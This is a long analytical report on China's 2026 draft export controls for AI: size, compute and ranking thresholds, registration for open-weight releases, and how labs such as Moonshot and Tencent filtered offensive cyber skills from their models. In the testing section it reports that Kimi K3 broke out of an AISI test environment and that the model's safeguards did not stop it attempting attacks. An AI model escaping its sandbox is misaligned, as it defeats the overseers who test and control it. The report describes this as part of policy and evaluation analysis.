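| Cybersecurity | AI that writes malicious code or alters it to avoid detection, and could attack sensitive systems | AI that helps to find software flaws |
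| Fake images, audio and video | Verification systems used against risks from sending Chinese network data abroad, at 95% accuracy or more | Detection systems at 98% accuracy or more; hiding information in images and video |
| Speech and language | None | Recognizing people by voice; translating Chinese and minority languages |
| Chips | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Connecting and managing more than 10,000 AI chips |

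### What the bans would cover

Several of the bans depend on how someone uses a technology. A company would need a license to export a high-performance agent for ordinary office work, but could not export a similar agent built mainly for a defense ministry or a power grid. The bans on cyberattack tools also refer to critical infrastructure, defense and core government systems.

The ban on models trained on core data works differently because it depends on the model's training data. Chinese law reserves the term "core data" for the most sensitive information, such as data related to national security or the foundations of the economy. The concern is presumably that a model can reveal parts of its training data, so exporting the model would also export some of that data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that the restriction would apply even if the original data stayed in China.

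An expert quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes this entry as a ban on "core large models", where "core" refers to the training data, not to China's best models. The draft does not ban any general-purpose model because of its size or capability.

Some Chinese lawyers had considered such a ban. At a roundtable in May, legal experts proposed a system under which basic open-source tools would need only a filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be kept off the public internet or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, which Reuters took as a possible hint of future policy. In October the ministries proposed only a license requirement for frontier models.

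### What would need a license

According to The Straits Times, the license requirements would cover design technology for AI chips made with 14-nanometer or more advanced processes, or with packaging that places several chips side by side or stacks them. The entries on computing clusters cover methods for keeping more than 10,000 chips working together, which a company needs to train a large model.

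The official explanation fits some of these entries better than others. MOFCOM says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop criminals or hostile groups from attacking sensitive systems. That is a good reason to control software that writes malicious code but a poor one to control memory chip design, which looks more like an attempt to protect a commercial advantage. ChinaTalk similarly places frontier models, chips and clusters mainly under intellectual property protection, and training data, cyber tools and minority languages mainly under state security. Officials may not make this distinction themselves, since Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

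Models trained on "important data" would also need a license. China's internet regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts a model if no more than 0.1% of its training data is important data and the developer meets further conditions, such as ensuring that the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. If officials counted in tokens, the limit for a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was, would be 36 billion tokens. A model is also exempt if the public can lawfully obtain the important data.

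Either this entry or the one on frontier models is enough on its own to require a license. A small medical model trained on sensitive health records could need one however few parameters it had, and 玉渊谭天 likewise says that size makes no difference to the data entries. A giant model trained entirely on public web pages could need one because of its size. Bloomberg's report of 16 October, in The Straits Times, combined the two entries, describing the requirement as applying to models that were trained on important data and had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten. On that version, Moonshot AI could have avoided the size test for Kimi K3 by showing that it had used no important data, but under the official wording the test would still apply.

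### Three tests for a frontier model

The entry on frontier models covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Developers used at least 10^26 operations to train it. An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

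"Core technology" includes the finished weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company that sent only its training code to a foreign partner could therefore need a license.

The first threshold comes from American rules. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order and his administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses it. MOFCOM says it referred to international practice. 玉渊谭天 criticizes the Diffusion rule for treating countries differently but does not mention that the Chinese draft uses the same number.

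### Why a very large model can pass the first test

A common approximation gives the amount of computing needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

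Only active parameters count here, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Most large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network has many parts and each token passes through only a few of them. The company has to store the whole model but avoids most of the computation, which suits Chinese labs because they are short of chips.

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which puts it above the size limit. It uses 95 billion of them for each token, so training takes about 6 × 95 billion, or 570 billion, operations per token. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 175 trillion tokens, nearly five times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. If Alibaba had trained Qwen3.8-Max on 36 trillion tokens too, the total would have been about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

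The mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of the gap. If Qwen3.8-Max used all its parameters for every token, its training would reach 10^26 operations after about 7 trillion tokens. Qwen4-Max is further from the threshold than its predecessor because it uses only 71 billion parameters per token. Alibaba could train it on about 235 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

These figures cover only the main phase of training. Labs then improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts large numbers of problems and learns from the results. This can take a lot of computing, but it would have to add about four times as much as the main phase used to put the 36-trillion-token example over the limit.

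### Which Chinese models the tests would catch

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25, according to estimates by the research organization Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. The computing test would therefore not yet cover any of them, but it would start to matter if Chinese companies obtained far more chips.

Several models already exceed the size limit. Epoch lists four entries above 2 trillion parameters since mid-2024: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 from the search company Baidu, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The Alibaba entries are probably the online and downloadable versions of one model, judging by their names and sizes. Qwen4-Max, which appeared after Epoch's count, also exceeds the limit.

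DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi have no model above 2 trillion parameters, though each has one near or above 1 trillion. ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The threshold covered three or four models in October 2026, but it could therefore cover most Chinese flagships within a few years unless MOFCOM raises it. The ministry might do so, because it has promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced.

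### Staying under two trillion

A developer can keep a model's parameter count just below the limit. Qwen3.8-Max would have fallen below it if Alibaba had made the model about a sixth smaller, probably with only a modest loss of quality. A company could also use its largest model privately to train a smaller one for release.

Designs like the 328-billion-parameter lookup table in Qwen4-Max can also complicate parameter counts. A future model with a 1.8-trillion-parameter network and the same table would be below the limit if officials counted only the network, and above it if they included the table.

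Publishing a smaller model might not avoid the rules completely, because the entry also covers the architecture of a model above the threshold. Alibaba's small Qwen4 model, for example, shares its architecture with Qwen4-Max. If officials interpreted the entry strictly, a company might need a license before it first published a new architecture, even in a small model.

ChinaTalk notes that companies also have a reason to publish large models early, because the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. Alibaba did not do this with Qwen4-Max.

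A laboratory could stay under the size limit by building a very good model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but it would still need a license if the model was among the ten best in the world.

### Top ten in what?

The ranking test is much vaguer than the other two. The draft refers to models at a "global leading level", which it explains as a top-ten place in public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organizations or large industrial platforms. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialized skills, global call volume (how often users send requests to the model), safety, training efficiency "or others".

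The draft does not name a ranking organization, and existing rankings often disagree because they use different tests. ChinaTalk interprets the wording to mean that a top-ten place on any one measure could be enough for a model to be covered. With two rankings for each of the five named measures, there would be 100 top-ten places. Many models would appear in several rankings, but the number covered would still be far more than ten.

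Kimi K3 is above the size limit, and it would very likely qualify on performance too, since it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in July. The performance test makes more difference to smaller models. Reuters described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as close to leading American models at a fraction of the price, so it could reach the top ten for some skill. A cheap model that many developers use could qualify on call volume without being especially capable.

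Because the draft includes safety, a company could need an export license for making one of the ten safest models in the world, even if a less careful competitor did not need one. Officials may have wanted to protect valuable safety methods, but the wording gives companies a small reason not to do well in public safety tests.

Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a model's status can change from week to week. A company might plan an open release for a model ranked twelfth and find it ranked ninth on the release date. A model that needs a license in March could be exportable without one by September, once newer models have pushed it down the list. This would let companies export older weights while the state keeps control of the newest, which may be what the ministries intend.

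玉渊谭天 presents all three tests as clear numerical limits that spare companies from guessing. This is broadly true of the limits on computing and size, but the "top ten" test is unclear unless officials specify which ranking to use. The same commentary reports that companies are now more concerned with whether officials will issue clearer operating instructions. MOFCOM could solve much of the problem by naming the rankings or publishing a list of covered models. If it does neither, companies will probably ask officials before releasing any strong model, giving the ministry more control than the numerical limits alone would.

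### The status of the draft

No final catalogue is known to have appeared since comments closed on 15 November. Akin's article, posted five days later, still describes the AI entries as proposals, but it also refers to the comment deadline as upcoming, so the text may predate it.

Earlier revisions took much longer than a few weeks. MOFCOM published one draft on 30 December 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023, almost a year later. It proposed controls on battery technologies on 2 January 2025 and added them that July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. If the AI rules take as long as these revisions did, they would become final between about late April and early October 2027. Two cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and MOFCOM may move faster now that it requires companies to register their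 exports.

The wording may change before then. The 2022 draft proposed seven new entries, but the final catalogue added only four. Han Kun reports that officials also narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. This time the ministries consulted the leading companies before publishing the draft, so they may have made most of the concessions already. The ranking test is the most obvious candidate for revision, because companies cannot reliably tell whether it applies to them.

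## How an open release passes through the rules

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list. The license requirements, the bans and the simplified approval for open-source releases are still proposals. A laboratory that publishes a model with more than 2 trillion parameters must therefore register before release, and may also need a license if the proposals take effect.

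### What companies must register now

Announcement 48 requires registration in four situations:

- A company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party.
- MOFCOM specifies some other kind of export by notice.

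Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of use abroad. In ChinaTalk's view, the rule on foreign owners effectively writes the Manus case into the export regime. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) that a minority investment would not by itself require registration if ownership and control stayed the same.

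The company files a form on MOFCOM's online platform with details of the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. According to ChinaTalk, the company also gives the technology's secrecy grade. Most of these questions suit a sale between two companies. A laboratory that publishes weights has no particular recipient or destination, and usually no price. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group.

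This change matters for open releases. Until October, a company exporting technology outside the catalogue only had to register the contract after it took effect, according to *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a Chinese legal guide on Mondaq. An open release normally involves no contract with a customer, so a laboratory could apparently publish weights without telling MOFCOM. The ministry now expects notice of listed technology before it leaves the country.

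Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, although they can consult the ministries. According to MOFCOM's Q&A, the purpose of registration is to learn about demand for exports and guard against risks. ChinaTalk infers that the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. For example, a company that licensed a model to a Singapore customer in September and still owed it a new version in December would need to check whether that delivery requires registration. Lawyers already disagreed about whether each update to an exported model is a new export, according to *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), another guide on Mondaq.

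### One model, four routes abroad

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters using only public text. The model exceeds the draft's size limit, but none of the proposed bans applies to it. The laboratory's duties depend on how it makes the model available abroad.

| Route | Required now | Required under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an API or app, with the model on servers in China | Apparently nothing | No export license |
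| Deployment on the laboratory's own servers abroad | Registration if a foreign subsidiary receives a license; otherwise unclear | Export license, possibly automatic |
| Weights licensed to a foreign customer | Registration | Ordinary export license in most cases |
| Weights published for download | Registration, judging by what MiniMax did | Automatic license |

**Use through an API or app.** Under MOFCOM's Q&A, the proposed controls on large models do not cover API calls, apps, websites or online software, because the weights stay in China. This removes a doubt raised by the 2025 guide on Mondaq, which warned that remote access to an algorithm might count as a technology export.

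The Q&A describes how the rules will apply once the new catalogue takes effect. Today's registration requirements don't clearly cover an API either, but Akin wrote in November that it was still unsettled which activities must be registered. If the laboratory also sent model files or controlled technical documents to an API customer, it would have to assess those separately.

MOFCOM also excludes "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device but doesn't define the term. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, suggests the term might cover compressed models on laptops or even on self-contained office servers. On that reading, companies could send fairly capable models abroad without a license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the "lightweight" label alone.

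A laboratory might copy its model to its own data center in Frankfurt to give European customers faster answers. The customers would still use an API, but copying the weights to Germany would be a technology export. Alibaba could face the requirements for technology exports if it deploys new versions of Qwen4-Max in the foreign regions where it sells access.

The draft offers an automatic license where the risks are relatively controllable. Its example is a company's own overseas cloud, which it describes as computing centers that Chinese companies build and operate themselves. A startup that rents servers from a foreign cloud provider might not qualify, so the rule could favor companies with their own cloud business, such as Alibaba.

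The current duty to register is clearest when the laboratory licenses the model to a subsidiary abroad, because the 2025 guide reports no exemption for transfers within a corporate group. If the same company owns both the sending and receiving servers, it is unclear whether the laboratory has to register, because nobody receives a license and ownership does not change.

If a laboratory licensed its weights to a foreign customer, such as a German carmaker that wanted to run the model on its own machines, it would have to register the deal today, even if it kept the intellectual property. Under the draft, it would generally need an ordinary export license.

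According to the 2025 guide, a company seeking a license first applies to the provincial commerce department, before signing a contract. The department reviews the technology together with the science authorities. If they approve, the company receives a letter of intent, signs the contract and then applies for the license. The guide found that companies rarely applied for and received such licenses, and that officials decided case by case. It suggests that a company's fame and world politics may affect the result.

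Greenberg Traurig therefore advises foreign customers that a hosted service may be easier to arrange than delivery of the weights. There may be exceptions for joint research using foreign resources. MOFCOM also promises to ease exports for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, so the customer's country could matter.

The laboratory would need an ordinary license to sell the model's weights to the carmaker, but only an automatic one to publish them for anyone to download. If officials refused to license the sale, the laboratory could apply to publish the weights instead, and the carmaker could then download them.

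This arrangement makes more sense if officials want Chinese models to spread widely without giving one foreign company private access to the best technology than if they only want to keep the technology out of foreign hands. A laboratory could not use the easier route to publish a model trained on core data, whose export the draft would ban.

### When a model counts as already public

The draft excludes AI technology that is already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. Greenberg Traurig treats a first release as an export that the company must assess. It rejects the argument a laboratory might make that uploading weights needs no approval because they become public at the moment of upload.

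The draft's structure supports the firm's view, because the proposed automatic license for open-source releases would serve no purpose if every new release counted as already public. Once a model is public, however, the draft would not control further copies of the same weights. A cloud company in Singapore could host them without asking MOFCOM, though it would still have to follow the model's own license.

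The exclusion should cover only what the company has published. DeepSeek could publish a model's weights and still need permission to export its private training code. A new version with different weights would need its own assessment.

A company could put a new architecture outside the future controls by describing it fully in a paper, while keeping the model's weights private. Alibaba may already have done something similar by publishing a small Qwen4 model in December, to the extent that it reveals the design of Qwen4-Max.

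### What an automatic license would involve

China's Foreign Trade Law already allows automatic licenses for goods when the government wants to monitor trade, and China has used them for imports since 2004. Colville reports that companies usually wait ten working days for one. China has no established procedure for issuing them for technology exports.

A wait of ten working days would hardly disrupt an open release. Alibaba waited ten calendar days between launching Qwen3.8-Max and publishing its weights, though no such rule required it to. Technology exporters might not even have to wait the full ten working days, since MOFCOM's spokesperson said the simplified measures would let exports "proceed upon registration", in the English version published by Global Times.

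It is less clear who could refuse or delay a license. Greenberg Traurig notes that the procedures and eligibility criteria have yet to be defined. Provincial departments handle ordinary technology licenses, but the ministries could assign open releases to another office. Officials might have to approve every complete application, or they might be free to request more information and require an ordinary license, which could delay a laboratory's planned launch.

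The drone rules that MOFCOM and two other agencies published on 19 October (Announcement 49) offer a possible template. Exporters of certain drone items can follow a simple process, registering information before each shipment, but they still need an export certificate before they ship the goods.

Officials have also withdrawn a similar shortcut for exports to particular customers. Han Kun (2026) describes a MOFCOM announcement that put 20 entities on a watch list because the ministry could not verify who would use dual-use goods sent to them, or how. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications. Exporters to those entities must apply for an individual license instead of obtaining a certificate by registering information.

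A watch list of customers would not work for open weights, because anyone can download them and pass them on. To keep an open model from a particular foreign company, MOFCOM would have to stop the Chinese lab from publishing the weights at all.

### The first registrations

On the evening of 22 October, the state-linked account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The Chinese wording, given in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, adds that both had completed open-sourcing and authorization for use abroad. The report came four working days after the announcement, far less than the usual wait for an automatic license for goods.

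Some English headlines made this sound like an official decision to let the models go abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) quotes the post, which refers to registration, a type of filing. But a company that is not allowed to export before filing could easily regard a completed registration as permission.

MiniMax confirmed on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some recent and upcoming models, according to Reuters, as quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. This is much better evidence than the post alone, and it shows that at least one company treated open publication as something to register.

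The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. The company had not replied to Reuters when the agency first reported the post, in a story The Standard ran as *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. Exame points out that the state media report named no model versions, destination countries or authorization documents.

Neither company appeared in Epoch AI's count of models above 2 trillion parameters. They may have registered because their upcoming models are larger, because they qualified under the vaguer top-ten test, or out of caution. Whatever the reason, the interim duty already affects more companies than the handful with models above the size limit.

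DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer on 20 October, the same week, shows how uncertain the limits are. DeepInfer is a system that helps AI models answer requests more efficiently. Colville thinks it might fall under the draft's entry on core technology for frontier models, which covers methods for running a model faster. DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which then ranked first by usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. A company's duty to register such a tool could therefore depend on whether MOFCOM accepts OpenRouter's ranking. DeepSeek may have registered DeepInfer before publishing it, but the state media post does not mention the system.

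After the news, MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17% on 23 October and Z.ai's by more than 8%, 聯合新聞網 reported. The post had not mentioned Z.ai, so investors probably expected that other companies could register too.

It is not known whether other laboratories have registered since then, or whether MOFCOM has refused or delayed any release. Outsiders might not learn of a refusal unless the laboratory disclosed it. The 2025 guide found no public way to look up the results of ordinary license applications, and a laboratory that wanted to stay on good terms with the ministry would have little reason to complain publicly.

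### Reasons to publish before the rules are final

If the Shanghai laboratory published its model's weights before the catalogue changed, it would only need to register the release, but if it waited, it would need a license. This is an example of the incentive to publish early that ChinaTalk noted.

The size of this advantage depends on how the company expects officials to behave. If it expects automatic licenses to arrive within a few days, publishing early saves only a little paperwork. If it fears that officials will start refusing them, it has a much stronger reason to publish early.

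Publishing early also has drawbacks. The laboratory might have to release an unfinished model or give up the sales it could make by keeping its best model closed. Early publication would protect only that version, since the next one would still need a license. A company that depends on good relations with officials might also avoid a release that looked like an attempt to escape the rules.

Interim registration lets MOFCOM watch for such a rush, because the ministry can learn that a laboratory plans to publish a large model and contact the company before the weights go online. The prospect of a rush may be one reason the ministry required registration before the rules were final. But Chinese laboratories already release models quickly to keep up with one another, so a burst of new open models would not by itself prove that they feared the new rules.

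### Paperwork or a gate

On a generous reading, Beijing wants to know what is leaving the country but will let most of it go. MOFCOM says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), the state-linked post argued that the ministry had given more detail about what it would not control than about what it would. The quick registrations in October fit this reading, although state media had an obvious interest in publicizing them.

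Other countries also require companies to report or seek approval for exports of important technology. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* cites South Korea, which requires prior declaration and approval for exports of listed technologies and for some foreign acquisitions. The comparison supports China's claim that export approval is common. It is less relevant to open weights, because a laboratory cannot control who receives a published model the way a company can control delivery of a factory process to a known buyer.

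Colville thinks monitoring is the more likely priority but warns that the ministries have created a way to delay, block or channel open releases. Once labs need a license, officials can stop a release by refusing or withholding the license, without a new law or a public ban. In 2025, MOFCOM disrupted rare earth supplies by processing ordinary export licenses slowly. It has not used automatic licenses this way, but companies could face similar delays if officials moved their releases to the ordinary procedure.

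Even before the draft, the government had some power to stop releases. Under the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM can, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology that is not in the catalogue, according to the 2026 guide on Mondaq. The new license would be easier to use against a single model because it would not require the State Council's approval each time.

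For now, the rules look more like paperwork than a barrier, but the final procedure will determine how easily officials could use them to hold back releases. A short deadline and a duty to approve complete applications would protect laboratories from quiet delays. If officials can instead send any release for ordinary review without giving reasons, a laboratory will need their goodwill to publish each frontier model.

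## Open releases that continued, and what was removed from them

Chinese laboratories kept publishing their best models after the registration duty began on 16 October 2026. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online less than three weeks later, and Tencent published those of its flagship, Hy4, on 20 November. Both companies had kept material on cyberattacks out of the training data, which by their account made the models worse at hacking.

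### The main releases of 2026

The table lists leading models from companies other than Alibaba, which published Qwen3.8-Max in August but kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. The last column shows whether each launch came before or after 7 July, when Reuters reported MOFCOM's meetings with the companies, and 16 October, when the draft export controls came out.

| Company | Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights published | Period |
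|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | April | April | before 7 July |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | by early July | by early July | before 7 July |
| ByteDance | Doubao | no date | closed as of July | before 7 July |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | after 7 July |
| MiniMax | H3, a video model | by 13 August | by 13 August, without some features | unclear |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 August | late August | after 7 July |
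| Tencent | Hy4 preview | 28 August | 28 August | after 7 July |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | September | after 7 July |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | after 16 October |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 4 November | 20 November | after 16 October |

ByteDance is the main exception. In July, three months before the government proposed any control on weights, Transpacifica described ByteDance's top products as closed. MiniMax published H3 but kept in its cloud some functions that affect the quality of the finished video, according to 华尔街见闻.

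Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most informative case because the proposed rules would clearly cover it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's limit of 2 trillion. Moonshot nevertheless announced a week after the draft that it would publish the weights by 4 November, and it kept to that date, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms. Moonshot probably would not have promised a date in public if it had expected MOFCOM to object. It may have wanted to publish while it only had to register, before a license became necessary. But it published the weights 12 days after launch, one day more than it had taken with Kimi K3 in July, so it does not seem to have hurried.

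Hy4 is much smaller, at 770 billion parameters, but the draft's ranking test might cover it. Tencent (2026) claims that Hy4 ranks second among Chinese models on one widely used index and first among open models on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they complete real users' tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro held that first place on 5 November but ranked 13th among all models, open and closed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. If officials had used the overall ranking, K3.1 Pro would therefore have been outside the top ten.

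Tencent published Hy4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but Moonshot wrote its own license for K3.1 Pro. A company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. This restriction on selling access matters because few people can run the model themselves. Its weights are about 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, still far too large for a consumer graphics card.

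### The wait between launch and weights

The delay between releasing a model and publishing its weights has grown at Tencent and Z.ai but barely at Moonshot. Tencent released and open-sourced the Hy4 preview together in August, then waited 16 days before publishing the final Hy4. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 at launch, which it had not done with some earlier versions, according to Kiến Thức's *AI Trung Quốc bất ngờ “học” cách tìm lỗ hổng*.

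The registration duty explains little of this. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both came out before it existed, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within four working days. Tencent also published the weights of a smaller model, Hy4 flash, on 18 November, a day after announcing it. The date comes from IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 flash 模型官宣开源*. If the ministry had been holding up open releases in general, Hy4 flash would probably have been delayed too.

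Z.ai said it needed about two weeks to evaluate the model's safety further and strengthen its safeguards. Tencent released Hy4's weights with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, and may have needed the time to finish it. Waiting also has a commercial advantage, which none of the companies mentions, because for a week or two customers who want the new model have to buy it from its maker.

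### Reach abroad and Xi's July speech

Chinese open models are widely used abroad. Alibaba's Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, and in October a DeepSeek model led the usage ranking on OpenRouter. In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping paired openness with security and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster points out that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, which predates modern language models. The phrase is therefore a weaker endorsement of open weights than it sounded to some listeners.

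The government's conduct is better evidence than the speech. Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials cannot have considered those releases an unacceptable risk. He lists benefits that may have influenced them. Open models bring Chinese technology into foreign companies' daily work, draw attention to startups that need investors and staff, and undercut American companies' prices. They also help labs that are short of chips, because customers who run a model on their own hardware do not use the chips the lab needs to train the next one.

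Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this tolerance, because Chinese internet users face identity checks and surveillance whichever model they use. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a clampdown. The companies' first voluntary limits on open models also concerned cyberattacks.

### What the companies say they did

Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported on 17 November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all recently reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their models. Z.ai had taken a different precaution in August.

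Moonshot gave the most detail. It found that hacking material had ended up in two later stages of training, one on additional text and one using reinforcement learning, and removed it from both while keeping general programming. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

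On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The public model therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the results when Moonshot announced them.

The comparison also shows that Moonshot had built a version that was better at hacking than the one it published. The accounts do not mention what the company did with it. If Moonshot kept it for internal use, the release was partly closed even though the weights of K3.1 Pro were public.

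Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to what it called defensive content. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent filtered out. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program works without its source code, and penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Defenders use both, so the filter probably also left Hy4 without some legitimate skills.

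According to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, Tencent kept training material on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. This defensive material also has some value to attackers, who might start from the same kind of program. Tencent reported that audits by two of its own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, found no obvious risk from offensive abilities. It gave no comparison with an unfiltered version in these accounts, so outsiders cannot judge how much the filter changed.

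Z.ai did not weaken GLM-5.3. It kept GLM-5.2's base model and trained it further on practical tasks, including finding software flaws. The model's cyber abilities then improved faster than Z.ai had expected. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*.

Z.ai used GLM-5.3's bug-finding abilities to help defenders before it published the weights. Working with Chinese security teams, it found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai began notifying the projects and set up a public ledger to track disclosure. It also launched a service that scans code for flaws, according to WIRED's *The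 Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

The projects were warned before the release, but probably not early enough. Only 53 of the findings were public when Z.ai announced the model, and it released the weights about two weeks later. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who could hardly have fixed most of the flaws by then. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could use it to search the same code for flaws.

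### What outside tests found

The best independent evidence concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released before announcing any limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model together in July and published the results through the American standards agency, NIST. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed reported that K3 never ran code of its own choice in 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models succeeded on 20 on average.

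The comparison makes the publicly available American models look more dangerous than they are, because the agencies tested them with their safeguards off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Ding and Anderson add that K3 broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not try to get into other companies' websites.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found K3 limited but improving. The model handled long tasks much more reliably than GLM-5.2 and recovered better from failed attempts, but in at least some runs its research on software flaws did not lead to a confirmed effect on security.

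GLM-5.3 seems to have come considerably closer to the American models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that open Chinese models are dangerous. The result is still believable because Z.ai's own figures also show a large improvement over GLM-5.2.

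The gap between open models and the best closed ones is narrowing. AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. If that holds, a company that weakens its open model delays the spread of a hacking skill by only months, unless other labs that release open models do the same.

These accounts include no outside test of how well the filtering at Moonshot or Tencent worked. Moonshot's published scores do at least put the reduction in proportion:

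| Model | ExploitBench | Moonshot's internal cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32%, in the government tests | no figure |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | no figure | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | no figure |

Even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as K3 had three months earlier. The two figures come from different testers, who may have used different settings, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. K3.1 Pro also scored well above GLM-5.3, so it may have been the strongest open model on this test when Moonshot published it. That would be compatible with the company's promise, which concerned the frontier of all models, open or closed, because American closed models were still ahead.

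On Moonshot's internal test, K3.1 Pro scored below a DeepSeek model that was already available. The unfiltered version would have scored above it, so by that measure the filtering kept Moonshot from setting a new record among Chinese models.

### How far the removed abilities can come back

How easily someone can restore a dangerous ability depends on how the company limited it. For example, filters on the company's servers do not come with the downloaded weights.

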